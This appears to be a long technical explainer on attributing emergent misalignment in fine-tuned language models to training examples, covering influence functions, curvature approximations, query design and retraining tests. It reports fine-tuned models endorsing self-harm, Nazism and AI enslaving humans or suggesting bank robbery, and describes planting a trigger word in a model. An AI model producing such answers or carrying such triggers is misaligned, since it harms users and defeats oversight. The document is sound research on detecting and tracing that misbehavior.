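# Choosing the Query Behavior When Attributing Emergent Misalignment to Training Data

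## What attribution computes and why it needs a chosen behavior

Developers usually train a large language model first on an enormous body of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that shape how it answers. This second stage, called fine-tuning, can affect the model's behavior well beyond the subject of the examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a surprising case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (an open model for programming), on 6,000 samples of code with security holes, none of which came with a warning to the user (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*). Afterwards the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including endorsements of self-harm, support for Nazi ideology and the view that AI should enslave humans (Fortune, 2025).

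Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two control experiments from the same study that narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples framed as educational, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. What the model learns also seems to depend on whether the assistant in the examples is behaving badly, as it is when it writes insecure code without telling the user, but not when it writes the same code for a lesson.

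Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce the effect. Researchers at Imperial College London got it from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than from insecure code, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a GPT-4o model that OpenAI fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. A user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o first suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. This request is an off-domain prompt, meaning one on a subject that the fine-tuning data does not cover.

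Researchers measure the effect by having a second language model, the judge, score the model's answers to a fixed list of open questions. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below a set threshold. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 44 questions with ten answers to each, scored them from 0 to 9, and counted any score under 3 as misaligned. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

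Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Paulo and colleagues estimated this for a set of 5,900 examples. One of the ten most influential examples tells a customer service worker with a three-year employment gap to say they spent it undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential tells a software engineer with fourteen years' experience to take a free beginners' course. Both are bad advice, and earlier work on emergent misalignment would have grouped them together.

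### The influence score

Attribution estimates how a model's behavior would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. The standard tool for doing this without retraining is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives a short derivation.

Write θ for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each training example has a loss ℓ, which is large when the model finds the example's text improbable, and training looks for the θ that makes the average loss L over all N examples as small as possible. Now add the loss of one example z a second time, with a weight ε that starts at zero. At the minimum the slope of the whole sum is zero:

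∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

When ε rises above zero, θ has to shift a little to keep this true. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the effect of the example on the parameters, and for a model of seven billion parameters it is a list of seven billion numbers that nobody can interpret. One therefore picks a single quantity φ that depends on the parameters and works out how much that moves. By the chain rule,

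score(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The rightmost term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the example's loss, and each entry is the rate at which that loss rises as one parameter increases. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so −∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which the example pushes the model. H, the Hessian or curvature matrix, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push along sharply curved directions, where a change would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it along flat ones, where a change would barely affect their loss. The query gradient, ∇φ, gives the rate at which φ changes with each parameter. Its product with the corrected push (ᵀ turns the column into a row) measures how far that push moves the model toward higher φ.

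The result is the influence score. If φ increases with misalignment, a positive score means that extra weight on the example makes the model more misaligned. Setting ε to 1/N approximates the change in φ from adding one copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N approximates the change from deleting it.

### Curvature, and what the cheap versions drop

Estimating the Hessian, H, takes the most computation. It has one row and one column per model parameter, so a model with seven billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Paulo and colleagues reduce the problem by training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and computing gradients for the adapter alone, but they still describe estimating the Hessian as very computationally demanding.

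The derivation also has a conceptual problem, because it assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many equally good minima, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Paulo and colleagues, for example, make a single pass over the data. H may then have no inverse, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the theoretical reason the classical formula breaks down for deep networks. The usual fix replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and adds a small constant to the diagonal so that an inverse always exists.

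EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes this repaired matrix practical to use through two independence assumptions. It first treats the network's layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. Within each layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so two small matrices can replace the block. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the block has 16 million rows, while the two small matrices have about 4,000 rows each. EK-FAC then keeps the axes implied by the small matrices and remeasures the curvature along each one. Kreer and colleagues object that the factoring introduces errors that remain however much data is used to fit it.

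Gradient cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the training example's gradient and the query gradient. It ignores curvature, in effect replacing H with the identity matrix. It also ignores the lengths of the two gradients, so a large training gradient and a small one in the same direction get the same score.

It is not settled how much these omissions reduce accuracy. Grosse and colleagues tested small networks and a language model of 810 million parameters, and found EK-FAC clearly more accurate than the plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature but keeps the lengths. The pretraining texts that the dot product ranked highest had no visible relation to the query. But on three sets of bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than cosine similarity, and used the faster cosine for most of their comparisons between models. Differences between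 the tasks probably explain this. An uncorrected score has far more chances for error when searching millions of assorted web passages than when sorting 5,900 short answers that look alike, and cosine similarity already removes one source of error, examples that rank high only because their gradients are large.

### The measurement function

Everything in the formula except φ comes from the model and its training data, even if it is only approximated. The person doing the attribution has to supply φ. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on near-exact attribution, defines φ as a measurement function that maps a trained model to one real number. Kreer and colleagues call it an observable. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the behavior of interest and adds the one firm requirement, that it be differentiable, because the score can't be computed without ∇φ.

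Beyond that, the mathematics leaves the choice of measurement open. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states this and notes that some choices work better in practice. Its experiments used the absolute error for networks that predict a quantity, a form of log-odds of the correct class for most classifiers, and the ordinary training loss for the language model GPT-2. These choices are reasonable because each task has a right answer, and the measurement follows from it.

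Emergent misalignment has no such answer key. People care about the misalignment rate, which is measured by counting how many of 440 answers score below the threshold. A tiny change to a parameter doesn't change the count over a fixed set of answers, so the count provides no useful gradient. Attribution therefore needs another quantity to represent the misbehavior, and researchers have mainly used three.

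- The log-probability of misaligned answers: φ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular bad answer, or a set of them, following a prompt.
- A judge's score of sampled answers: φ is the average grade that a judge model gives to what the model itself writes, with a device for getting a gradient out of it.
- A projection onto a direction inside the model: φ is the extent to which the model's internal activations point along a vector that tracks misaligned behavior.

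All three also need a query, meaning the prompts, and any answers, on which one computes φ. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless, helpful conversations. One of them, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, looked aligned on the standard questions regardless of the mixture's proportions. When a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, it gave misaligned answers, more often as the share of insecure code rose. With only the standard questions as the query, there would have been almost nothing to trace in that model, although the training data had changed it.

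### The same data with two queries

A toy example shows how much scores can depend on φ. Suppose a model has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query gradient and the example's pull −∇ℓ. Three training examples, A, B and C, have pulls (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Two researchers choose different measurement functions to capture the same misbehavior. The first function has gradient (1, 0.2) and the second has gradient (0.2, 1). Example A scores 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.0 for the first researcher and 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0.6 for the second.

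| Example | Pull on the parameters | Score with query gradient (1, 0.2) | Score with query gradient (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The first researcher ranks the examples A, C, B and the second ranks them B, C, A. If asked to delete the worst example, the first would delete A and the second would delete B, which the first considers the least harmful. Neither has made an error, and both used the same data, model and method.

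Switching to cosine similarity does not help, because both rankings stay the same. With the first query gradient, the cosines are 0.98 for A, 0.96 for C and 0.61 for B. With the second, they are 0.20 for A, 0.61 for C and 0.96 for B. Only A's lead in the first ranking shrinks, because cosine similarity ignores the length of A's gradient.

Curvature can reorder examples too. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, the first researcher's scores become 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, which flips the ranking. But H has a true value that better approximations get closer to, while φ has none until someone specifies the behavior they mean.

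These numbers are invented and chosen to produce a reversal. The two query gradients are about 67 degrees apart. The rankings would have agreed if the gradients had pointed in nearly the same direction, so we need experiments to find out whether real measurement functions disagree like this about real training sets.

### Checking a ranking by retraining

Any ranking of this kind is an estimate. The true effect of a single example seems easy to define as the change in φ when the example is removed and the model is retrained from scratch, a procedure called leave-one-out retraining. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls repeated retraining on modified datasets "prohibitively expensive" for large models, and a set of 5,900 examples would require 5,900 new models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, also stresses that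 the starting weights and batch order differ from run to run, so the same data can yield different models. Paulo and colleagues train twelve models per condition to average out this randomness, and at that rate leave-one-out would take 70,800 training runs.

Even that would not be enough, because the effects are too small. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 1,180 career-advice examples that their scores ranked highest, a fifth of the total, the misalignment rate fell by about 5 percentage points, an average of 0.004 points per example. Changing one of the 440 answers moves the rate by 0.23 points, about fifty times as much, and the sampling error on 440 answers exceeds 2 points. Detecting the effect of one average example would take roughly hundreds of thousands of retrained models. A smoother φ than the misalignment rate would cut the sampling error but would not reduce the differences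 between training runs.

It is also doubtful that influence scores for neural networks estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues) found that the two had a correlation of 0.999 for logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum, but only 0.032 for a small neural network. The network's scores correlated at 0.974 with a different quantity, the change from starting at the trained network and undoing the example's effect, with a penalty on any other change to the parameters or predictions. Retraining from scratch also introduces other differences, such as reaching a different minimum or training for longer. An influence score therefore describes local changes to the model one already has.

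The practical substitute is the filter-and-retrain test, which works on blocks of examples. It involves scoring every training example, sorting the set, removing a fixed share from the top, say 20%, and fine-tuning the original model again on the rest, using several random seeds. The same procedure is repeated with 20% removed from the bottom, and again with 20% removed at random. Every model answers the same questions, and the judge scores the answers. If the ranking is good, removing the top lowers the misalignment rate more than random removal does, and removing the bottom raises it. The gap between the misalignment rates after top and bottom removal is a convenient single figure for comparing rankings.

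The random removal serves as a control because a smaller training set means fewer training steps, which might itself reduce misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' data, removing a random 20% made almost no difference, and repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps also changed little. Given Bae and colleagues' result for single examples, influence scores might not have passed a test that involves retraining from the original model. Summing over a thousand small effects and averaging over seeds presumably makes a weak signal detectable.

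A ranking can pass this test even if only its two ends are in order and the middle is shuffled. To check the middle, Paulo and colleagues cut the sorted list into ten equal parts and trained separate models on each part. The misalignment rate rose with predicted influence along the whole list, though not at every step. This supports the order of the parts, which had 590 examples each, but does not test the order within a part.

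## Tracing the log-probability of misaligned answers

The simplest measurement function starts from a misaligned answer that already exists as text. For the user who needed money quickly, it might be a reply recommending a bank robbery. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on everything before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. With p for the prompt and c for the answer,

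φ(θ) = log Pr(c | p; θ)

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues) used this function to trace a model's toxic language to the web text it trained on. Studies of facts, grammar and data selection have used closely related functions.

The case for it begins with the gradient. The log-probability changes smoothly with the parameters, so one backward pass through the network gives ∇φ. Fine-tuning also works on this same quantity. It minimizes the negative log-probability of the answers in the examples, so φ is minus the training loss on one more example, the query q, which the model never trained on. Putting −ℓ(q) in place of φ in the influence formula gives

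score(z) = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Both gradients are now of the same kind, the same code computes them, and H describes the curvature of the same loss. The score estimates how much a little more training on z would lower the loss on the misaligned answer. A lower loss means the model is more likely to write that answer.

Computing the scores requires no judge and no direction extracted from the model's activations, so errors in either can't enter at that stage. Someone still has to decide which answers count as misaligned, but only once, and others can check that decision by reading the answers. The log-probability can also be computed for a model that seldom misbehaves. Even if no sampled answer is misaligned, the log-probability of the bank-robbery reply still changes whenever the model does.

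The weakness is that one answer is a tiny part of the misbehavior. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The misalignment rate sums the probabilities of a vast number of such answers. A training example could make the robbery reply more probable and most other misaligned replies less probable. How well φ represents misalignment therefore depends on which answers the query includes and how it combines them.

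### Choosing the answers

Coalson and colleagues argue that toxicity takes too many forms for one query to capture, so they average the gradients of many toxic completions. This takes little extra compute because the influence score is linear in ∇φ. The average score over many answers equals the score of the average gradient, so only that one gradient has to be multiplied by H⁻¹. They also varied the number of queries, half of them toxic and half safe. With 1,000 queries, the resulting model was clearly more toxic than with the full set of about 84,000. Using 10,000 worked nearly as well as the full set, and 50,000 brought no further gain. Studies of emergent misalignment use far fewer queries, but they also search thousands of short examples instead of a billion tokens of web text.

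Averaging scores across queries can also mislead. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) note that opposite scores cancel and a few very large ones dominate the rest. A training example that strongly promotes power-seeking answers and discourages reckless medical ones would average out near zero. They instead rank the training examples separately for each query, then add up the ranks or count votes for the examples at one end of each ranking. This often beat plain averaging on text-classification data with deliberately wrong labels. Nobody knows yet whether it also works better for misaligned answers, where no label is wrong in the same simple sense.

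The answers can come from the model under study or from another source. Coalson and colleagues first tried the model's own completions, but it produced toxic text too rarely, and with too little variety, to make a useful query. They instead used continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and continuations, that a toxicity classifier had flagged. A strongly misaligned model does not have this problem. Paulo and colleagues sampled 440 answers from the misaligned model itself, and about 200 were misaligned. At a rate of 1%, the same sampling would yield about four.

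Answers written by another author can contain phrasing, greetings or punctuation that are as improbable under the model as the harmful advice, and all of these contribute to the gradient. A query built from such answers probably measures in part how readily the model would pick up that author's style. On-policy answers avoid this because the phrasing is the model's own.

### Weighing the tokens

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in an average over answers a 200-token reply can count up to ten times as much as a 20-token reply. Dividing each sum by the answer's length gives the two replies equal weight, but then each token in the short reply counts ten times as much as one in the long reply. For a single answer the choice makes no difference, because dividing φ by the answer's length divides every score by the same number. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou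 and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses plain sums. It compares pairs of sentences of nearly the same length, so dividing by length would change little. The choice could matter a good deal for free-form answers to open questions.

Tokens also differ in weight according to how confidently the model predicts them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, make this exact by comparing the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1−p)]. The derivative of the first with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the second is −1/[p(1−p)], so

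∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by one minus its probability, so the multiplier is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1. If a misaligned answer is sampled from a model that has fully learned to give it, the model may confidently predict the words that make the answer harmful, and those words would then contribute almost nothing to the query.

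Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *TRAK* (2023) uses the log-odds because theory and experiment both suggest that they depend almost linearly on which examples are in the training set. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared several outputs for tracing facts and found little difference, with the ordinary loss slightly ahead. But Yu and colleagues found that switching to log-odds improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times on an existing benchmark of facts. The conflict may arise because TRAK multiplies by a correction factor that turns log-odds gradients back toward those of the ordinary loss, while Yu and colleagues drop this factor.

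Their gain, however, came entirely from applying log-odds to the training documents. Every query in their benchmark had a one-token answer, for which switching to log-odds only rescales ∇φ and does not change the ranking. In a query made of long misaligned answers, log-odds would shift weight between tokens, and the effect of that is an open question.

### The margin over an aligned answer

A query made of misaligned answers alone also measures everything else about them. Paulo and colleagues give the ability to offer advice and to write in English as examples of what all answers share. A contrastive query subtracts an aligned answer to the same prompt, so that the shared part cancels. Write s for the log-probability of an answer. The margin is

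m = s(aligned answer) − s(misaligned answer)

A positive m means that the model finds the aligned answer more probable. One can use −m directly as φ. Dai and colleagues instead pass the margin through a logistic loss, for a reason that applies to misalignment as well. Whether the model prefers the right sentence is a yes-or-no matter, and so, like the misalignment rate, it has no useful gradient. The logistic loss is a smooth substitute:

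φ = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Since σ′(m) = σ(m)σ(−m), its gradient is

∇φ = −σ(−m) ∇m

The factor σ(−m) sets the weight of each pair in the average. A pair with m = 2, where the model finds the aligned answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, has a weight of 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. A pair with m = −1, where the model leans toward the misaligned answer, has a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, about six times as much. The query therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model misbehaves or nearly does. Dai and colleagues justify this by noting that a confidently correct preference is less likely to change. The same reasoning could also apply to a confidently wrong preference, but the weight approaches 1 as m becomes very negative.

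This scheme works poorly for long answers. The sentences in the grammar study are short and differ in little more than a word, so their margins stay small. Two free-form answers of different lengths can easily differ by 20 in summed log-probability, and a margin of 20 has a weight of about two billionths. Most pairs would then count fully or not at all, depending largely on answer length. Dividing the summed log-probabilities by length, or using −m without the logistic loss, would avoid that.

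Dai and colleagues tested their query by retraining. They trained five small models (67 million parameters each) on Wikipedia text and studied fifteen grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement of "themselves" with its subject. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again from the same starting weights. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy on held-out pairs fell further than it did after removing a random group matched for sentence length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3, so the sentences the query found mainly affected that phenomenon.

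That is good evidence for a contrastive log-probability query, with two reservations. Dai and colleagues did not run a version without the contrast, so we don't know how much of the success came from it. Also, a pair of sentences that differ in one word isolates the grammar almost perfectly, but an aligned and a misaligned reply to a request for money differ in tone, length and subject as well as in morals, and a margin between them would measure all of these differences.

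### Shared words and shared topics

The main objection to log-probability queries is that they retrieve training text that resembles the answer on the surface. Part of the reason lies in the arithmetic. In a linear layer, one token's contribution to the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the activation a that enters the layer and the gradient h at its output. Leaving curvature aside, the dot product between a query token and a training token is then

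(a · a′)(h · h′)

Two tokens influence each other strongly when they have similar activations entering the layer and similar gradients at its output. The same word in a similar sentence tends to produce similar activations, so when the query is the bank-robbery reply, a training example about money tends to score higher than one about gardening, even if its gradients are no closer to the query's.

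The extreme case is influence computed only on the word-embedding layer, where every word has its own row of parameters, so two texts interact only through words they share. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which favored this layer, responds to this criticism that markers for the start and end of a text occur in every input, and their gradients reflect the meaning of the whole text. In its example, two related sentences with no words in common scored 1.15 through these markers, and a less related pair scored −0.05.

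The objection is not new. According to Vitel and Chhabra, Han and colleagues used influence functions to look for spurious artifacts in training data as early as 2020. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues tried to trace language models' factual statements to the training texts behind them. According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), existing influence methods failed to do this reliably. Yu and colleagues report that influence functions also did worse in those experiments than BM25, a search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, without using the model.

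*Under the Influence* (2026) classified the ten most influential sentences for queries about facts. Of these, 66% mentioned only one of the entities in the fact, and just 19% mentioned them together. This is partly reasonable, since sentences that mention a single entity are far more common and do teach a model something about it. Yu and colleagues ruled out that explanation by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They then added distractors, documents with the same wording as the query but about an irrelevant function. The share of correct documents that TRAK retrieved fell to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's share fell too. Only a few tokens in each document carried useful signal, and averaging over the whole document diluted it. In one test with a plain dot product of gradients, the share retrieved was 0.01. Keeping only the ten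 highest-scoring tokens per document raised it to 0.30, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

In studies of emergent misalignment, a query built from a single answer carries the greatest risk of finding training data that merely shares words with that answer. Averaging the log-probability over many answers reduces the influence of wording specific to any one of them, and *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) suggests how well this can work. It estimated which web pages would most improve a model's average log-probability on tasks such as reading comprehension. Models trained on those pages outperformed a model trained on randomly chosen data with ten times the compute. The chosen pages often looked nothing like the task, and some looked like nonsense, so the log-probability can find useful data that shares no obvious words with the query.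 Standard methods that choose pages by their textual similarity to the task did no better than random choice on two of the four tasks. However, *DSDM* also measured success by log-probability, while a study of misalignment must also examine what the model writes.

Averaging can't remove what all the answers have in common. The grammar study shows how much a contrast helps with that. Its influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the queries than random sentences did, with BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores did less damage than removing the influential ones. For a pair about patients and a couch, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which shares the reflexive and the structure around it but not the topic.

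IF-GUIDE is closer to the misalignment case, because Coalson and colleagues traced log-probabilities but measured the toxicity of the retrained model's output. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored every document against the average toxic query, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but the model was also less fluent by then. Removing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged worked better, lowering the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations from 0.557 to 0.339. This poor result is strong evidence against the query, because most web text is harmless and a good ranking could easily have separated it from the rest.

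The top documents often scored high because of punctuation and words like "the". Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of safe completions from that of toxic ones, scored single tokens instead of documents, and favored documents with many high-scoring tokens. Instead of filtering, they trained the model to give the selected tokens a low probability. On the larger Pythia-410M, worst-case toxicity fell from 0.571 to 0.135. When they kept the new training objective but went back to the plain toxic query and simple token selection, it fell only to 0.445. The changes to the query and the selection therefore accounted for much of the reduction, but the comparison removes both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

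Their contrast is also loose because the toxic and safe completions follow different prompts. The subtraction therefore cancels punctuation and common words but keeps any subject that appears more often in toxic text. A contrastive query for emergent misalignment can improve on this by using two answers to the same prompt.

### A planted behavior with a known cause

In all of these studies, the researchers did not know in advance which real examples had caused the behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a publicly released test in which the cause is known. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples seeded the habit over 200 training steps. The model then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several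 answers to each prompt and learns from their rewards relative to one another. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The answers that received the bonus are the true cause, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

In a closely matched earlier run, Nautiyal retrained without these answers, which lowered the share of test prompts that produced the planted word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Retraining without an equal number of random answers did not change it.

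The study compares three ways of building the query from the gradient of producing the planted word. The constructed target puts the word at the start of a reply. The in-context target uses the word where it occurs in the model's own answers. The minimal-pair target uses a written sentence containing the word and subtracts the gradient for the same sentence with a neutral word in its place.

Nautiyal then compared the in-context and constructed targets with the gradient of the planted word's tokens in sampled responses. On the three seeds, the cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 for the in-context target, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 for the constructed target. Some agreement with the in-context target is unsurprising, since both gradients come from the same word in the same kind of setting. The constructed target contains exactly the right word, yet on the third seed it pointed away from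 the behavior, so a ranking based on it would have favored the wrong answers. This is the best evidence so far for preferring on-policy answers to written ones in a log-probability query.

Finding the right direction for a few tokens was not enough to find the right training answers. Nautiyal first gave all answers in a training step one shared gradient, ranked them, and counted how many of the top-ranked answers had received the bonus. The targeted methods reached precisions of about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.09 for chance, but a control that ignored the target and ranked by gradient size did about as well.

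| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision by step, best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Precision by step, gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision by step, chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Separation of single answers, direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Separation of single answers, gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The size control beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. This is because, under GRPO, a prompt produces no update when all its answers earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so large gradients marked the steps in which the planting took place. Among the early steps that did produce updates, every method, including random choice, came within about 0.03 of chance. This was unavoidable because answers from the same step shared a gradient and therefore had identical scores.

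Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each answer, using fresh answers sampled from a saved version of the model, and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. A still simpler baseline, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which Nautiyal calls fluency, equaled or beat the gradient methods tested on the same answers on every seed. On the third seed it scored 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the best directional score. Because 82 to 93% of the sampled answers contained the planted word, an answer without it was unusual for this model and had a low probability, so any score that tracks probability would have appeared to detect the behavior.

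The fluency confound matters particularly for a log-probability query, because fluency is the log-probability of the training answer. A heavily misaligned model raises the same risk because its misaligned answers are its fluent ones. In Paulo and colleagues' fine-tuning data, neither an example's loss nor its length predicted much of its effect, so the confound may be weaker there. However, their query was not a plain log-probability, and their examples were written answers instead of samples from the model.

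The lower two rows of the table give the separation after Nautiyal removed the effect of fluency and used the minimal-pair target. Direction beat guessing on two seeds and gradient size beat it on two, but not the same two. When Nautiyal drew a new sample of answers from the second model, unchanged, the directional score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. No seed met the success criterion Nautiyal had fixed beforehand. The planted habit also varied in strength between identical runs, appearing on anywhere from 40% to all of the test prompts.

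So a clean contrast was not enough, at least when one gradient represented a whole answer and the planted word was a small part of it. The minimal pair was also a written sentence, not the model's own wording. No target combined a contrast with the model's own wording, and the cosines suggest that this combination is the one to try.

However, BehaviorTrace planted one token in one small model and did not study emergent misalignment. Because the planted word has a fixed spelling, searching for it nearly recovers the true cause without attribution. The gradient-size result depends on how GRPO scales rewards, and the fine-tuning that usually produces emergent misalignment has no such scaling. Misalignment also has no single token to build a target from. In the reply about quick money, it might lie in the word "rob", the cheerful tone, or the lack of a warning.

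## Tracing a judge's score of sampled answers

The main reason to use the judge's score as φ is that experiments define emergent misalignment by it. They calculate the misalignment rate from the judge's scores, so those scores are the natural thing to trace when looking for the training examples that raised the reported rate. The log-probability of a set of misaligned answers only tends to rise along with that rate. The judge also scores the whole reply about quick money, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether its misalignment lies in the word "rob", the cheerful tone or the missing warning.

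### From a score to a gradient

Let R(c) be the misalignment score that a judge gives to an answer c, with higher scores for worse answers. R depends only on the text, and a tiny change to the model's parameters doesn't alter an answer already written, so R, like the misalignment rate, provides no useful gradient. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) describes this problem for non-differentiable metrics in general and suggests a remedy from reinforcement learning.

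The remedy is to average over every answer the model could give, instead of the few it happened to give. The probabilities of those answers change smoothly with the parameters, so the average score does too:

φ(θ) = Σ_c Pr(c | p; θ) R(c)

Only the probabilities depend on θ, which gives

∇φ = Σ_c R(c) ∇Pr(c | p; θ)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇Pr = Pr · ∇log Pr, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over answers drawn from the model:

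∇φ = Σ_c Pr(c | p; θ) R(c) ∇log Pr(c | p; θ) = E[R(c) ∇log Pr(c | p; θ)]

One can estimate the gradient of the expected score by sampling k answers, having the judge score each one, multiplying each score by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averaging the k products. This doesn't require the derivative of the judge's score R, so the judge can be another language model, a person or a fixed rule. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* presents the method as a way to train translation systems on a quality score for whole sentences, and connects it to the REINFORCE algorithm that Williams published in 1992.

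We can check the formula on a model with a single parameter and two possible answers. Suppose it recommends a robbery with probability 0.25 and freelance work with probability 0.75, and the judge scores these replies 9 and 1. Let θ be the log-odds of the robbery reply. The average score is 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3. The probability of the robbery reply changes with θ at the rate 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the average score changes at 8 × 0.1875 = 1.5. The log-probabilities of the two replies have derivatives 0.75 and −0.25, so the formula also gives 0.25 × 9 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 × (−0.25) = 1.5.

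Influence is linear in ∇φ, so putting this gradient into the influence formula connects the judge's score to the log-probability queries of the previous section. A training example's influence on the average score equals the average, over the sampled answers, of its influence on each answer's log-probability multiplied by the judge's score for that answer. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity in *CUPID* for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, where the score is +1 if the robot completes its task and −1 if it fails. They stress that influence on an action's log-probability shows which demonstrations led the robot to act that way, but not whether the action was good. By ranking demonstrations by their influence on the outcome, they matched the best results on a standard simulated benchmark using less than a third of the data.

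Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, used this gradient to choose fine-tuning data for language models. They objected that existing methods pick the examples that most reduce the loss on reference answers, while developers care about results such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests. Tracing these results selected better data than tracing the loss, and models trained on the selected subsets often outperformed models trained on all the data. NICE also works without reference answers if a reward model can grade the model's answers, and a misalignment judge can serve as that reward model. But Wang and colleagues compared NICE with tracing the loss on reference answers and measured task performance, so their result only suggests that tracing a judge's score would work better than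 tracing the log-probability of a model's own misaligned answers.

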